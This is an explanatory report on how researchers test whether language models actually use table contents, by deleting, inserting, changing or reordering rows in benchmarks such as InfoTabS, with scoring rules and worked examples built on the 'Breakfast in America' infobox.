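# Testing whether language models use the contents of a table by deleting, inserting, changing and reordering its rows

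## Why a right answer does not show that the model read the table

People use language models to get information out of tables such as company accounts, sports results or the box of facts beside a Wikipedia article. Researchers measure how well a model does this by giving it a table and questions with known answers, and counting how many it gets right. A right answer does not show that the model used the table, because the wording of the question may have given the answer away, or the model may have learned the fact from its training text. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by editing the table, often a single row or value at a time, and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

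### Two tasks

In claim checking, also called tabular natural language inference, a model receives a table and a written claim and decides whether the table entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In table question answering, the model receives a table and a question and has to produce the answer itself. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) separates questions that need only one cell, such as "How many floors does the Fosh Tower have?", from questions that require comparing several cells, such as "Who received the least amount of votes?"

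Guessing succeeds much more often in claim checking. With three equally common labels, a blind guess is right a third of the time, while a blind guess at a building's number of floors is nearly always wrong. A claim-checking score therefore means little unless we know how well a model could score without the table.

### How a table becomes text

Most language models take in a sequence of text, so researchers have to turn a table into text first. *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) used a template to turn each row into a sentence. A row about the equipment used in dressage became "The equipment of Dressage are horse, horse tack." The grammar is poor, but the format suits a model built to read sentences. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) used the same method and gave the pattern as "The key of title is value".

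With newer models, the table usually goes straight into the prompt, the text that a user sends. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) puts the question first, then the table's name, its column names and its rows as comma-separated values, with an instruction to use only the supplied tables. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts the table before the question. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) supplies the table as text, as an image, or as a file that the model opens by running code.

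Text format seems to matter little. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) compares Markdown and HTML versions of the same tables and finds differences within the margin of error for most models. But any text format puts the rows in some order. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the information in a table does not depend on the order of its rows, while a language model processes its input as a strict sequence. The model can therefore use a row's position as a cue, even when position has nothing to do with the question.

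### InfoTabS and the running example

Gupta, Mehta and colleagues built InfoTabS, a dataset of 23,738 pairs of a table and a claim. The tables are 2,540 infoboxes, the two-column summaries on Wikipedia pages, with a key such as "Length" on the left and its value on the right. Paid workers looked at a table and wrote three sentences about it: one true given the table, one false, and one that might or might not be true. The instructions discouraged easy tricks, such as adding "not" to a true sentence or changing a number.

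Each of the three test sets has 1,800 pairs. The standard set, α1, resembles the training data. For α2, experts changed a few words in each true or false claim to reverse its label, for example by changing "in the 21st century" to "before the 21st century". The α3 set uses tables on subjects absent from the training data, such as diseases and festivals.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues explain their tests using one table from the dataset, and this report uses the same table as its example from here on. The table describes *Breakfast in America*, an album by the band Supertramp. The third column, added here to the original infobox, names the claim from the list below that each row is relevant to.

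| Breakfast in America | | Claim the row bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 29 March 1979 | release claim |
| Recorded | May–December 1978 | recording claim |
| Studio | The Village Recorder (Studio B) in Los Angeles | none |
| Genre | pop; art rock; soft rock | length claim |
| Length | 46:06 | length claim |
| Label | A&M | none |
| Producer | Peter Henderson, Supertramp | none |

Four claims go with it:

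- The length claim: "Breakfast in America is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes." The table entails it, and a reader needs both the Genre row and the Length row to see that.
- The release claim: "Breakfast in America was released at the end of 1979." The Released row contradicts it.
- The recording claim: "Most of Breakfast in America was recorded in the last month of 1978." The table leaves it open, since the Recorded row gives a span of months and not how the work fell within it.
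- The track claim: "Breakfast in America has 6 tracks." No row mentions tracks, so this too is open.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

The best-known result on InfoTabS comes from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples of the task), and it scored 74.88% on the standard test set, compared with 84.04% for people. Judged by these scores alone, the model seems to read tables fairly well, though not as well as a person.

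When trained on the claims without any tables, the same model scored 60.48%. Two further controls kept a second piece of text in the input but made it useless. One replaced every table with the words "to be or not to be", and the other paired each claim with some other table at random.

| What RoBERTa-large received | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and its own table | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 |
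| Claim and a random other table | 65.11 | 52.55 | 50.21 |
| Claim and "to be or not to be" | 59.78 | 48.91 | 46.37 |
| Claim only | 60.48 | 48.26 | 48.89 |
| Guessing | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

On the standard set, the full model scores about 42 points above guessing, and the claim-only model scores 27 points above guessing without the table. The table made practically no difference to the accuracy of BERT-base, a smaller model, which scored 63.54% with the table and 63.45% without it.

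The claim-only score measures how well a model can answer from the claims alone. It does not show that RoBERTa-large ignores the table two times out of three, because a model given the table can look up the Length row even for a claim whose wording would have been enough. The remaining 14 points also do not prove that the model read the right rows. The main reason for testing the model on edited tables is that comparing two accuracy figures cannot settle either question.

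### Where else a right answer can come from

The wording of a claim is the best documented source of right answers that don't depend on the table. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" all predict the contradiction label in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels. The problem remains when a language model writes the claims. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on SNLI that saw only the claims was right on 72% of SNLI's human-written test claims and 88% of claims written by GPT-4.

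How well the wording of a claim predicts its label differs between datasets. TabFact, another collection of claims about tables, has two labels, so guessing yields about 50%. In *GLEAN*, Wang (2026) trained a simple classifier on surface features of TabFact and got 51.7%, which suggests that those features reveal little about the label. But the classifier saw only word and number overlap, the size of the table and seven cue words such as "not" and "most", so it would have missed subtler patterns in the phrasing.

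It is harder to rule out that the model answered from memory. InfoTabS tables come from Wikipedia, as does part of RoBERTa's training text. A model that has memorised the article on *Breakfast in America* could confirm the length claim from an empty table. Memory could also raise the claim-only score, since the claims name their subjects. But one of the older baselines, a simple classifier called a support vector machine, scored 60.61% on the claims alone using single words and word pairs, with no prior training on Wikipedia, so wording by itself is evidently enough for a score of that size. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models had strongly memorised two well-known public datasets, Iris and Wine, and showed signs of memorising a third, Adult, mainly in its headers and first rows. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) raises the concern that earlier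 exposure to test data inflates benchmark scores.

Zhou and colleagues add two cues that a model can use in table question answering, the position of a row and the frequency of an answer. Most tables in these datasets are sorted lists, so a model can often name whoever received the fewest votes by copying from the last row, without comparing any numbers. A model can also be right by guessing a common answer. When the researchers deleted the relevant cells from a set of financial tables, two of the fine-tuned systems still got some questions right, and in every such case the answer was "2019".

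### Testing by controlled edits

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues assume that if a model bases its answers on the table, a controlled change to the table should have a predictable effect on the answers. They test this with four edits.

Deleting a row removes evidence. Without the Length row, the table no longer shows whether the length claim is true, but deleting the Producer row should not affect that claim. Inserting a row, such as a list of the album's singles, adds information and should rarely change a label that the existing rows already determine. Changing a value can reverse the correct label. For example, the release claim becomes true if the release date changes from March to December 1979. Reordering the rows keeps the information the same, so no answer should change.

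The same idea applies to question answering. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the correct answer is Olsson, the candidate with the fewest votes (4). If Olsson's count is changed to 361, the correct answer becomes Leslie, and a model that still answers "Olsson" has not taken the new number into account.

Tables suit this kind of test better than prose because the rows of an infobox are mostly independent, whereas cutting one sentence from a paragraph may spoil the next. An experimenter can remove the Genre row and know what the remaining table does and does not support. A wrong answer is evidence against the model having based its answer on the table, but a correct answer is only consistent with the model having done so. A model that repeats its first answer regardless of the edit will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

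### Which models the tests cover

The tests span several generations of models, and recent papers sometimes test older systems. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on InfoTabS. Zhou and colleagues tested four table-specific systems built between 2020 and 2022 (TaPas, TAPEX, OmniTab and Binder) and two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Wang tested TaPas and TAPEX again in 2026.

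The other 2026 studies mostly prompt models without training them further. Dong and colleagues used open models with up to 14 billion parameters, along with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. Wang and Liu tested GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and eight open models, and Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini. Several of these are the small, cheap versions in their model families.

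Fine-tuned and prompted models can also take different shortcuts. A fine-tuned model has seen thousands of examples from the dataset and can learn its patterns, such as the phrasing of false claims or the frequency of "2019". A prompted model has had fewer chances to learn these patterns, unless its training text included the dataset, but it has usually been trained on far more facts about the world and can recall more of them.

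Accuracy has risen a good deal over the same period, at least in question answering. On questions from WikiTableQuestions, a standard collection based on Wikipedia tables, the best system that Zhou and colleagues tested answered 58% correctly. Dutta and colleagues report 81% for GPT-5.4 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.6 on intact tables from the same collection, though with a different selection of questions. On InfoTabS, scores for models of moderate size have changed less. *From Table to Cell* (2026) lists 75.74% for HIPPO-8B, close to RoBERTa-large's score in 2020.

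## What a correct model should do after each edit, and how responses are scored

To judge a model's response to an edit, we have to know what the right response would have been. In claim checking, this mostly follows from the meaning of the three labels. *TabPert* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool for editing tables and their associated claims, explains the labels as true, false and "can't be determined". Each label describes the claim given the table, and we need slightly more exact definitions to work out how an edit affects it.

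A table rules out some situations and allows others. The table for *Breakfast in America* rules out the album lasting two hours, but allows it to have six tracks or twelve, because no row mentions tracks. A table entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation the table allows, and contradicts it if the claim is false in all of them. If the claim is true in some of these situations and false in others, the claim is neutral.

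This leaves open how much else the reader may know. To see that the Released row contradicts the release claim, a reader has to know that March is not at the end of the year. But the track claim is neutral even though someone who owns the record could count the tracks. So a reader may use general knowledge, such as the order of the months, but not separate knowledge about this album. The line between the two is not sharp. For example, it is unclear whether knowing that A&M is a record company counts as general knowledge. Gupta and colleagues say more loosely that background knowledge matters but the table has to remain the primary evidence.

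### Deleting, inserting and reordering rows

Deleting a row removes a restriction, so every situation that was possible before is still possible, and there may be new ones. If the original table entailed the claim, the claim is still true in all the old situations, so the shorter table cannot contradict it. The claim stays entailed if it is also true in all the new situations, and otherwise becomes neutral. By the same argument, a contradicted claim stays contradicted or becomes neutral. A neutral claim was true in some of the old situations and false in others, and all of these are still possible, so it stays neutral.

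Inserting a row, unlike deleting one, can rule out situations that fit the table but cannot add any. A claim that was true in all of them, or false in all of them, stays so in those that remain, so entailed and contradicted claims keep their labels. A neutral claim can stay neutral or become entailed or contradicted. If the new row conflicts with the rest of the table, no situation fits and the labels lose their meaning, so Gupta and colleagues insert only rows whose key the table does not already have.

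Reordering the rows of an infobox leaves the possible situations exactly as they were, so every label should stay the same.

| Edit | An entailed claim may become | A contradicted claim may become | A neutral claim may become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete any row | entailed, neutral | contradicted, neutral | neutral |
| Delete an irrelevant row | entailed | contradicted | neutral |
| Delete a relevant row | neutral | neutral | neutral |
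| Insert a row | entailed | contradicted | anything |
| Reorder the rows | entailed | contradicted | neutral |
| Change a value | anything | anything | anything |

A change can be valid by these rules and still be a mistake. If a model moves the length claim from entailed to neutral after the Producer row is deleted, the general deletion rule does not count this as invalid, because the same move would have been right for some other row. Gupta and colleagues make this kind of mistake in one example, where they insert a row listing four of the album's singles and write that the track claim becomes contradicted. But an album with four singles can easily have six tracks, so by the definition above the claim stays neutral. The mistake doesn't affect their results, since no move out of neutral counts as invalid after an insertion.

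Experimenters can use a stricter rule if they know which rows are relevant to a claim. Deleting an irrelevant row should not change the label, but deleting a relevant one should make an entailed or contradicted claim neutral. If the model keeps its original label after a relevant row is deleted, its response is scored as invalid.

The stricter rule for relevant rows works only if each of them is necessary, and some relevant rows are not. The length claim needs both the Genre row and the Length row, so deleting either makes it neutral. But the false claim that *Breakfast in America* is a jazz album with a length of 30 minutes is contradicted by both rows. If one is deleted, a reader can still reject the claim using the other, yet the rule counts this as an invalid failure to change. Deleting all the relevant rows together avoids the problem. The problem is also limited in InfoTabS, where,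 according to Gupta and colleagues, most claims relate to only one or two rows.

### Changing a value

Changing a value amounts to deleting a row and inserting a new version of it. Deleting the row can make an entailed or contradicted claim neutral, and inserting the new version can make a neutral claim entailed or contradicted. Changing a value can therefore turn any label into any other, so researchers can't score this edit from the label definitions alone. They need either the correct label for each edited table or an assumption about which label changes are unlikely.

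In their automatic test, Gupta and colleagues pick a row that lists several items and replace one of them with an item from the row with the same key in a random other table. If another genre replaces "pop", they expect the length claim to become contradicted. They assume that a random item will very rarely make a false claim true, so they treat a change from contradicted to entailed as invalid, though they grant that it is feasible. This is mostly reasonable, because almost any replacement for "pop" makes the claim that the album is a pop album false, whereas the claim that it is a jazz album becomes true only if the new item is "jazz". But when the new item is "jazz", a correct reader who now accepts the claim is scored as having made an invalid change.

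The written rule also does not match the published figures. If only a change from contradicted to entailed were invalid, the rates for claims that the model first called entailed or neutral would be zero, but they average 0.14% and 0.11%. The count must therefore include at least one kind of change from each label. Since an update can properly cause any of these changes, a rate above zero for this edit is weak evidence of a mistake.

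Gupta and colleagues also delete one row and then insert a different one. For this combination, the rate of invalid label changes is 4.57% for entailed predictions, 8.13% for contradicted predictions and zero for neutral ones. These rates fit a rule that lets a neutral claim take any label but forbids a direct switch between entailed and contradicted. The rule is sound as long as the inserted row is compatible with the deleted one, because at least one situation then fits both the old table and the new one, and a claim cannot be both true and false in that situation. The rows are incompatible if, for example, "Running time: 125 minutes" replaces "Length: 46:06", since the two cannot both be right even though the key is new. The rates would also fit a stricter rule that counted a change from entailed to neutral as invalid, but that rule would be mistaken, since the deletion may have removed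 the evidence.

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by working out the correct label for every edited table. Jain and colleagues built their tool so that a user can change the table, record the new labels of the claims and highlight the relevant rows. An edit is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same and label-flipping if it reverses. *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) applies the same distinction to edits of the claims, and flips some labels by replacing one unit of measurement with another. Someone has to check which kind each edit is, because intuition is unreliable. In an audit of 1,000 edited items, Wang found that swapping a value mentioned in the question rarely left the correct label unchanged.

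### Complete and incomplete tables

The deletion rules assume that a missing row means missing information. This suits an infobox, where the lack of a Genre row doesn't mean that the album has no genre. But we normally take a table of election results to list every candidate, so a missing row means that there was no such candidate. Database researchers call the first reading the open-world assumption and the second the closed-world assumption.

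The two readings give different results for counts, superlatives and words like "only" and "most". For example, the vote table from Zhou and colleagues gives Olsson 4 votes and Leslie 15. An editor could add an invented third candidate, Berg, with 400 votes, and then delete Olsson's row.

| Claim | Labels before and after, if the table is complete | Labels before and after, if it may be incomplete |
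|---|---|---|
| Leslie received the fewest votes | contradicted, then entailed | contradicted, then neutral |
| Exactly three candidates stood | entailed, then contradicted | neutral, then neutral |
| Only one candidate got fewer than ten votes | entailed, then contradicted | neutral, then neutral |
| Most candidates got fewer than 100 votes | entailed, then contradicted | neutral, then neutral |

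If the table is complete, deleting a row reverses the labels of all four claims, which the deletion rule counts as invalid. The labels reverse because the claims are partly about the list itself, and a shorter list is a different list rather than the same list with a gap. If the table may be incomplete, all four claims obey the rule. So the rule is fine as long as whoever labelled the claims read the tables as possibly incomplete.

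InfoTabS is not quite consistent about whether information missing from a table is unknown or false. The track claim is neutral, so a missing row counts as unknown. But Gupta and colleagues expect the length claim to become contradicted after another genre replaces "pop", so they must be assuming that the Genre row lists all of the album's genres. If the list could be incomplete, an album listed as jazz, art rock and soft rock might also be pop, and the claim would be neutral.

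The complete reading is the usual one in table question answering. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is how many album entries a table contains. When they remove one entry, the correct answer changes from 2 to 1, and it would be odd to reply that the number is now unknown. This reading is useful to experimenters because it gives the edited table a definite correct answer, which a person or a program can work out from the remaining rows.

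The correct response depends on whether the edit removes a whole row or only empties a cell. If the edit deletes Olsson's vote count but leaves the name, a reader can see that a value is missing and can't tell who received the fewest votes. If it deletes the whole row, the answer is Leslie, and an experimenter who expects the model to decline to answer would mark a correct answer as wrong.

### Questions about the order of the rows

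Some questions depend on the order of the rows, so a model should change its answer when the rows move. Zhou and colleagues give the example "What is the name of the actor in the first row?" They used a list of words to find such questions and removed them. Dong and colleagues searched for words such as "first", "last" and "top" and then had people check the results. They also kept the header row at the top, since moving the column names into the middle of the table would change the table's meaning.

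Zhou and colleagues' filter removed around 10% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions and 3% of those in TAT-QA, a collection about financial tables, whereas Dong and colleagues' filter removed 3.0% and none, respectively. The human check probably explains part of the difference, because a word list alone also catches questions like "Who finished first?", which a model can answer from a column of finishing places whatever the order of the rows.

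Both filters may miss a table whose row order carries information that no column repeats. If a table lists runners in finishing order but gives no places or times, shuffling the rows removes the information needed to answer "Who won?". That question contains none of the three words that Dong and colleagues mention, so their reviewers may never have seen a question like it.

### How researchers score the responses

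For claim checking, the main measure is the invalid-change rate, calculated separately for each label the model gave before the edit. It is the share of claims with that starting label that get an invalid label after the edit, so a model that reads the table perfectly scores zero.

The starting label is the model's own prediction, which may be wrong. If a model labels the length claim contradicted, then labels it entailed after the rows are reordered, the change is invalid even though the new label is right. The score measures consistency, and a correct model would give a claim the same label whenever the information is the same.

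Gupta and colleagues compute the rate for each of the three labels and average the three with equal weight, which makes their averages hard to compare between edits. After an insertion, the rate for neutral is zero whatever the model does, so the average is a third lower than it would be over the two labels on which a model can fail.

For question answering, the basic measure is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, which is strict. When Zhou and colleagues had two people answer questions about edited tables, most mismatches involved percentage changes, where the annotators sometimes left the minus sign off a negative number. Dong and colleagues use a looser measure, in which another language model, Gemini 2.5, rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with the reference. This model is not given the table, so reordering the rows cannot affect its ratings directly.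 Over 500 examples, its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings, which is good but leaves room for errors that exact match would not make.

Zhou and colleagues report two measures of what an edit does. Exact match difference is exact match after the edit minus exact match before it, so a negative number means that the system got worse. Variation percentage looks at the questions one by one:

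variation percentage = (C2W + W2C) / N

Here C2W is the number of questions on which the system goes from correct to wrong, W2C is the number on which it goes from wrong to correct, and N is the number of all questions. In the same notation, exact match difference is (W2C − C2W) / N. Changes in opposite directions cancel in exact match difference and add up in variation percentage. Two imaginary systems that answer ten questions before and after a reordering show how far apart the measures can be:

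| | Right before | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Right after | Exact match difference | Variation percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 points | 40% |
| System B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −20 points | 20% |

Exact match difference shows that row order affects system B but not system A, while variation percentage shows that system A is twice as unstable as system B. Exact match difference is enough to tell how many answers will be right on shuffled tables, but variation percentage is needed to tell whether row order influences the answers.

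The exact match difference and the variation percentage together show how many answers changed in each direction. Subtracting the exact match difference from the variation percentage and halving the result gives the share of questions that went from correct to wrong, and adding the two and halving the result gives the share that went from wrong to correct. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the rows and columns of tables, GPT-3.5 had an exact match difference of −17.32 points and a variation percentage of 26.15%, so about 21.7% of the questions went from correct to wrong and about 4.4% from wrong to correct.

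Variation percentage does not count a switch from one wrong answer to another. In claim checking, if a model calls an entailed claim neutral and then, after a reordering, calls it contradicted, the change is invalid but does not add to the variation percentage because both answers were wrong. If the edit is supposed to change the answer, researchers also have to compare the second response with the new correct answer. A system that correctly answers "Olsson" before the edit and "Leslie" after it then counts as right both times.

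The counterfactual gap is accuracy on the original tables minus accuracy on the same tables after an edit has made some of their values false in the real world. A positive gap therefore means that accuracy fell after the edit. As with exact match difference, answers that become correct cancel out answers that become wrong.

### Expected scores for three imaginary models

Three models whose workings we know make it easier to see what each measure can detect. The first, a perfect reader, always gives the correct label. The second ignores the table and answers from the wording of the claim, and is right 60% of the time. The third guesses, choosing each label with probability 1/3, independently each time. In the label-flipping test, every claim is entailed or contradicted, and for simplicity we assume the second model never labels these claims neutral. In the relevant-row test, every deleted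 row is necessary.

| Test and measure (all in %, gaps and differences in points) | Perfect reader | Ignores the table | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited tables | 100 | 60 | 33 |
| Delete an irrelevant row: invalid-change rate | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Delete a relevant row: invalid-change rate, starting from entailed or contradicted | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| Delete a relevant row: invalid-change rate, starting from neutral | 0 | 0 | 67 |
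| Insert a row: invalid-change rate, starting from entailed or contradicted | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Insert a row: invalid-change rate, starting from neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reorder the rows: invalid-change rate | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Reorder the rows: difference in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reorder the rows: variation percentage | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Change values, label-preserving: counterfactual gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
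| Change values, label-flipping: counterfactual gap | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Change values, label-flipping: variation percentage | 0 | 100 | 44 |

The model that ignores the table never changes its answer, so it matches the perfect reader wherever the answer should stay the same. It fails only when the edit removes a relevant row or changes a value that decides the label. With reversed labels, all its right answers become wrong and all its wrong answers become right, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% and its variation percentage is 100%.

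A real model of this kind behaves much as expected. The claim-only model that Gupta and colleagues trained scored 60.89% on the original claims and 27.68% after annotators edited the tables to reverse the labels. The second figure is below 40%, presumably because the model labelled about 11% of the claims neutral, which was wrong both before and after the edits.

The guesser does badly on most of the invalid-change rates, but it has the same counterfactual gap as the perfect reader, zero, because its accuracy is at chance both before and after the edit. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if accuracy on the original tables is high. The guesser's variation percentage of 44% is also unrelated to the edit. The chance of being right and then wrong is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, and the chance of the reverse is the same, so the total is 4/9 even if the table doesn't change. Any model whose answers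 are partly random will show a smaller amount of this variation, which an experimenter can measure by running the model twice on the unedited tables.

Averaging over the labels can hide the difference between a model that ignores the table and one that guesses. After a relevant row is deleted, the first has invalid-change rates of 100%, 100% and 0% on the three labels, and the second has 67% on each, so both average 67%.

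## Deleting rows to find which ones a model depends on

If a model bases its answer on a particular row, deleting that row should usually change the answer. Gupta and colleagues used this idea to test RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning it on InfoTabS. In one experiment they deleted each table's rows one at a time, whether or not the row was relevant to the claim. In another they deleted only rows that people had marked as relevant, and in a third only rows left unmarked. After each deletion they compared the model's new label with its original one.

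The table gives the invalid-change rates, averaged over the three test sets (in %).

| Label before the deletion | Any row | Irrelevant rows | Relevant rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 6.0 | 6.1 | 75.8 |
| Neutral | 4.5 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Contradicted | 3.3 | 6.0 | 78.6 |

The model handles deletions almost as well as a perfect reader, which would score zero, when the deleted row can be any row in the table. But when only relevant rows are counted, it does worse on entailed and contradicted predictions than guessing, which would score 67%.

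### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the difference comes from the scoring rule. RoBERTa-large usually predicts the same label after a deletion. An unchanged label is always valid under the any-row rule, but under the stricter rule for relevant rows it is valid only if it is neutral.

Most of the deletions in the any-row experiment removed rows that were irrelevant to the claim. The tables in α1 and α2 have nine rows on average, and those in α3 have thirteen. A follow-up study, *Right for the Right Reason* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found that 54% of claims have one relevant row and 38% have two. The workers who wrote the claims often wrote about birth dates, genres and release dates, and mostly ignored rows such as website, budget and language.

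The published rates let us estimate how often a deletion hit a relevant row. For neutral predictions the rule is the same in all three experiments, since any other label is invalid. The any-row rate should therefore be a weighted average of the other two. If w is the share of deletions that removed a relevant row, then on α1

4.43 = 8.39w + 3.90(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.12 for α2 and 0.08 for α3, or about one row in eight and one row in thirteen. This fits the size of the tables if most neutral claims have a single relevant row.

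Gupta, Zhang and colleagues report about six irrelevant rows for each relevant one, so we learn little about the relevant rows from an average over all rows. At that ratio, even if we scored every deletion by the strict rule for its kind of row, the overall rate for entailed predictions would be only about 16%.

RoBERTa-large does respond to the deletion of relevant rows in particular, but much too seldom. The 75.8% rate means that 24.2% of entailed predictions became neutral after a relevant row was deleted, as they should. After an irrelevant row was deleted, at most 6.1% became neutral. For contradicted predictions, the figures are 21.4% and at most 6.0%. A model that ignored the table would never change to neutral, and one that guessed at random would do so a third of the time in both cases.

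When the model does change its prediction after losing a relevant row, it often picks the wrong label. It switched from entailed to contradicted much more often than the reverse, and from neutral to contradicted more often than from neutral to entailed. A reader who assumed the infobox was complete would make the same mistake, because they would treat missing information as false. But the model would also produce this pattern if it had simply learned to answer "contradicted" whenever it found nothing in the table to match the claim.

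### Comparing the model's rows with people's

Gupta and colleagues also compared the rows the model depends on with the rows that people consider relevant. Five workers marked the relevant rows for each claim without seeing its label, and the majority decided which rows counted. The development set and the three test sets contain 7,200 pairs of a table and a claim. The researchers excluded the 2,400 neutral claims and another 200 for which the majority had marked no row, leaving 4,600 pairs.

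For each pair, they deleted the rows one at a time and noted every row whose deletion changed the model's prediction. Precision is the share of the noted rows that people had marked as relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant rows that were noted. For example, people would mark Genre and Length as relevant to the length claim. If only deleting the Length row or the Producer row changes the prediction, precision and recall are both one half.

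Over the 4,600 pairs, precision averaged about 41% and recall 40.9%. The model's accuracy on the same pairs was 70%. The last column of the following table gives its accuracy within each group, calculated from the other two columns.

| Which relevant rows the model depends on | Share of pairs (%) | Correct predictions (% of all pairs) | Accuracy within the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 27 | 21 | 78 |
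| Some of them | 21 | 12 | 57 |
| None of them | 52 | 37 | 71 |
| All pairs | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Most of the 52% are pairs in which no single deletion changed the prediction, which make up 46% of all pairs. The model depended only on irrelevant rows in the remaining 6% or so. Gupta and colleagues' description of the 52% as cases where the model uses incorrect rows as evidence is therefore misleading.

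The average precision doesn't show this either. If no deletion changes the prediction, there are no rows to compute a precision from, and the researchers seem to have counted such pairs as zero. Had they left them out, the average would cover only the remaining 54% of pairs. The 27% of pairs with the right rows would then bring it to at least 50%, which is above the 41% average (assuming that the model depended on no extra rows in those pairs). If they did count them as zero, precision was about 76% in the pairs where at least one row mattered.

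The recall of 40.9% helps break down the 76% to 79% of invalid responses to relevant-row deletions. It means that, in an average pair, deleting a relevant row changed the label about 41% of the time, but only 21% to 24% of relevant-row deletions moved the label to neutral. Together, these figures suggest that about one deletion in six made the model switch directly between entailed and contradicted, and that the model kept its label in about 60% of cases. The comparison is rough because the figures come from slightly different sets of claims and use different averages.

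More than half of the correct predictions, 37 of the 70 percentage points of accuracy, came from pairs where no relevant row made a difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that we can't trust a model with 70% accuracy to select the right evidence. The accuracy within each group doesn't fit well with a natural explanation, that the model got these claims right from their wording or from memory. If depending on relevant rows made the model accurate, its accuracy on pairs where it depends on some of them should fall between its accuracy on the other two groups, but it is the lowest of the three, at 57%.

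The model's confidence may explain this better. A model that is nearly undecided between two labels will change its answer after almost any edit, and undecided predictions are also more likely to be wrong. A confident prediction can stay the same when any one row is deleted, whether the confidence comes from the table or from the wording of the claim. If this explanation is right, the 46% of pairs where no row seemed to matter include some where the model used strong evidence from the table.

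### What an unchanged answer can mean

A model may therefore use a row even when deleting it doesn't change the label. Another row may carry the same information. Deleting the row may also lower the model's confidence without changing which label it ranks highest. Or the model may use the row when it is there, guess from the wording when it isn't, and reach the same label both times.

Two rows can give the same information about a claim. For example, the Released row shows that "Breakfast in America came out after 1977" is true, because it gives the date 29 March 1979. The Recorded row also shows this, because it gives 1978 and a band can't release an album before recording it. The following table shows how three imaginary models would respond to deletions.

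| Rows deleted | Correct label | Model that uses both rows | Model that uses only the Released row | Model that ignores the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | entailed | entailed | entailed | entailed |
| Released | entailed | entailed | neutral | entailed |
| Recorded | entailed | entailed | entailed | entailed |
| Released and Recorded | neutral | neutral | neutral | entailed |

If we delete only one row at a time, we can't distinguish the model that uses both rows from the model that ignores the table. Only the model that overlooks the Recorded row seems to depend on either row, because it gives a wrong answer when the Released row is deleted. Deleting both rows together distinguishes the model that uses both from the one that ignores the table.

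It therefore matters whether Gupta and colleagues deleted one relevant row or all of them in their relevant-row experiment. They describe the method as deleting "a relevant row instead of a random one", but some of their captions refer to relevant rows in the plural. They most likely deleted one row at a time, as in the any-row experiment. The distinction makes no difference for the 54% of claims with a single relevant row, but for the others the rule may have counted some correct responses as invalid.

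The rows left after a deletion may still settle a claim that has several relevant rows, but this can't explain all of the model's failures. Of every 100 claims, 54 have one relevant row and 38 have two. If we assume the other 8 have three, deleting the relevant rows one at a time takes 54 + 76 + 24 = 154 deletions, and 35% of these involve a claim with a single relevant row. The assumption most favourable to the model is that the other 65% always left enough evidence to settle the claim, so the model was right to keep its label. The model moved from entailed to neutral in 24% of deletions. Even if all of these moves were on claims with a single relevant row, the model would still have failed on about 31% of the deletions for those claims (11 out of 35).

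The true share of failures is surely much higher than 31%, because many claims with two relevant rows can't be checked without both. The length claim is one example, and Gupta, Zhang and colleagues give another, the false claim that the album came out in the month recording ended. Assuming that people marked the right rows, overlap between rows may therefore explain part of the 76%, but not all of it.

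A harder problem is that the model may guess when the row it needs is missing. Suppose it matches "46 minutes" with the Length row when the row is present. After the row is deleted, it may still answer "entailed" because the claim sounds like the true claims in its training data. That answer is a mistake because nothing in the edited table supports it, and someone who gives the model an incomplete table would get the same kind of unsupported verdict. But the mistake does not show that the model ignored the Length row in the original table.

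A changed label does not prove that the model used the deleted row's contents, because deleting a row also shortens the input and moves all the later rows up. Deleting an irrelevant row changed 4% to 6% of labels, which gives an idea of how often these side effects change a label. Deleting relevant rows changed many more labels, so most of that difference must come from the rows' contents, but one changed label for one claim is weak evidence that the model used the row.

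### Deleting several rows at once

When rows overlap, an experimenter can delete all the relevant ones together. The deletion rules still apply, since Gupta and colleagues point out that two successive deletions allow the same label changes as one. Zhou and colleagues similarly delete all the relevant cells in question answering. If the answer changes, however, the experimenter can no longer tell which row was responsible.

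To find out whether two rows are alternatives or the model needs both, the experimenter can delete different subsets of rows and look for the smallest ones that change the answer. If a model can use either Released or Recorded to check whether the album came out after 1977, the experimenter must delete both rows to change its answer. A model that checks the length claim properly needs both Genre and Length, so deleting either one changes its answer.

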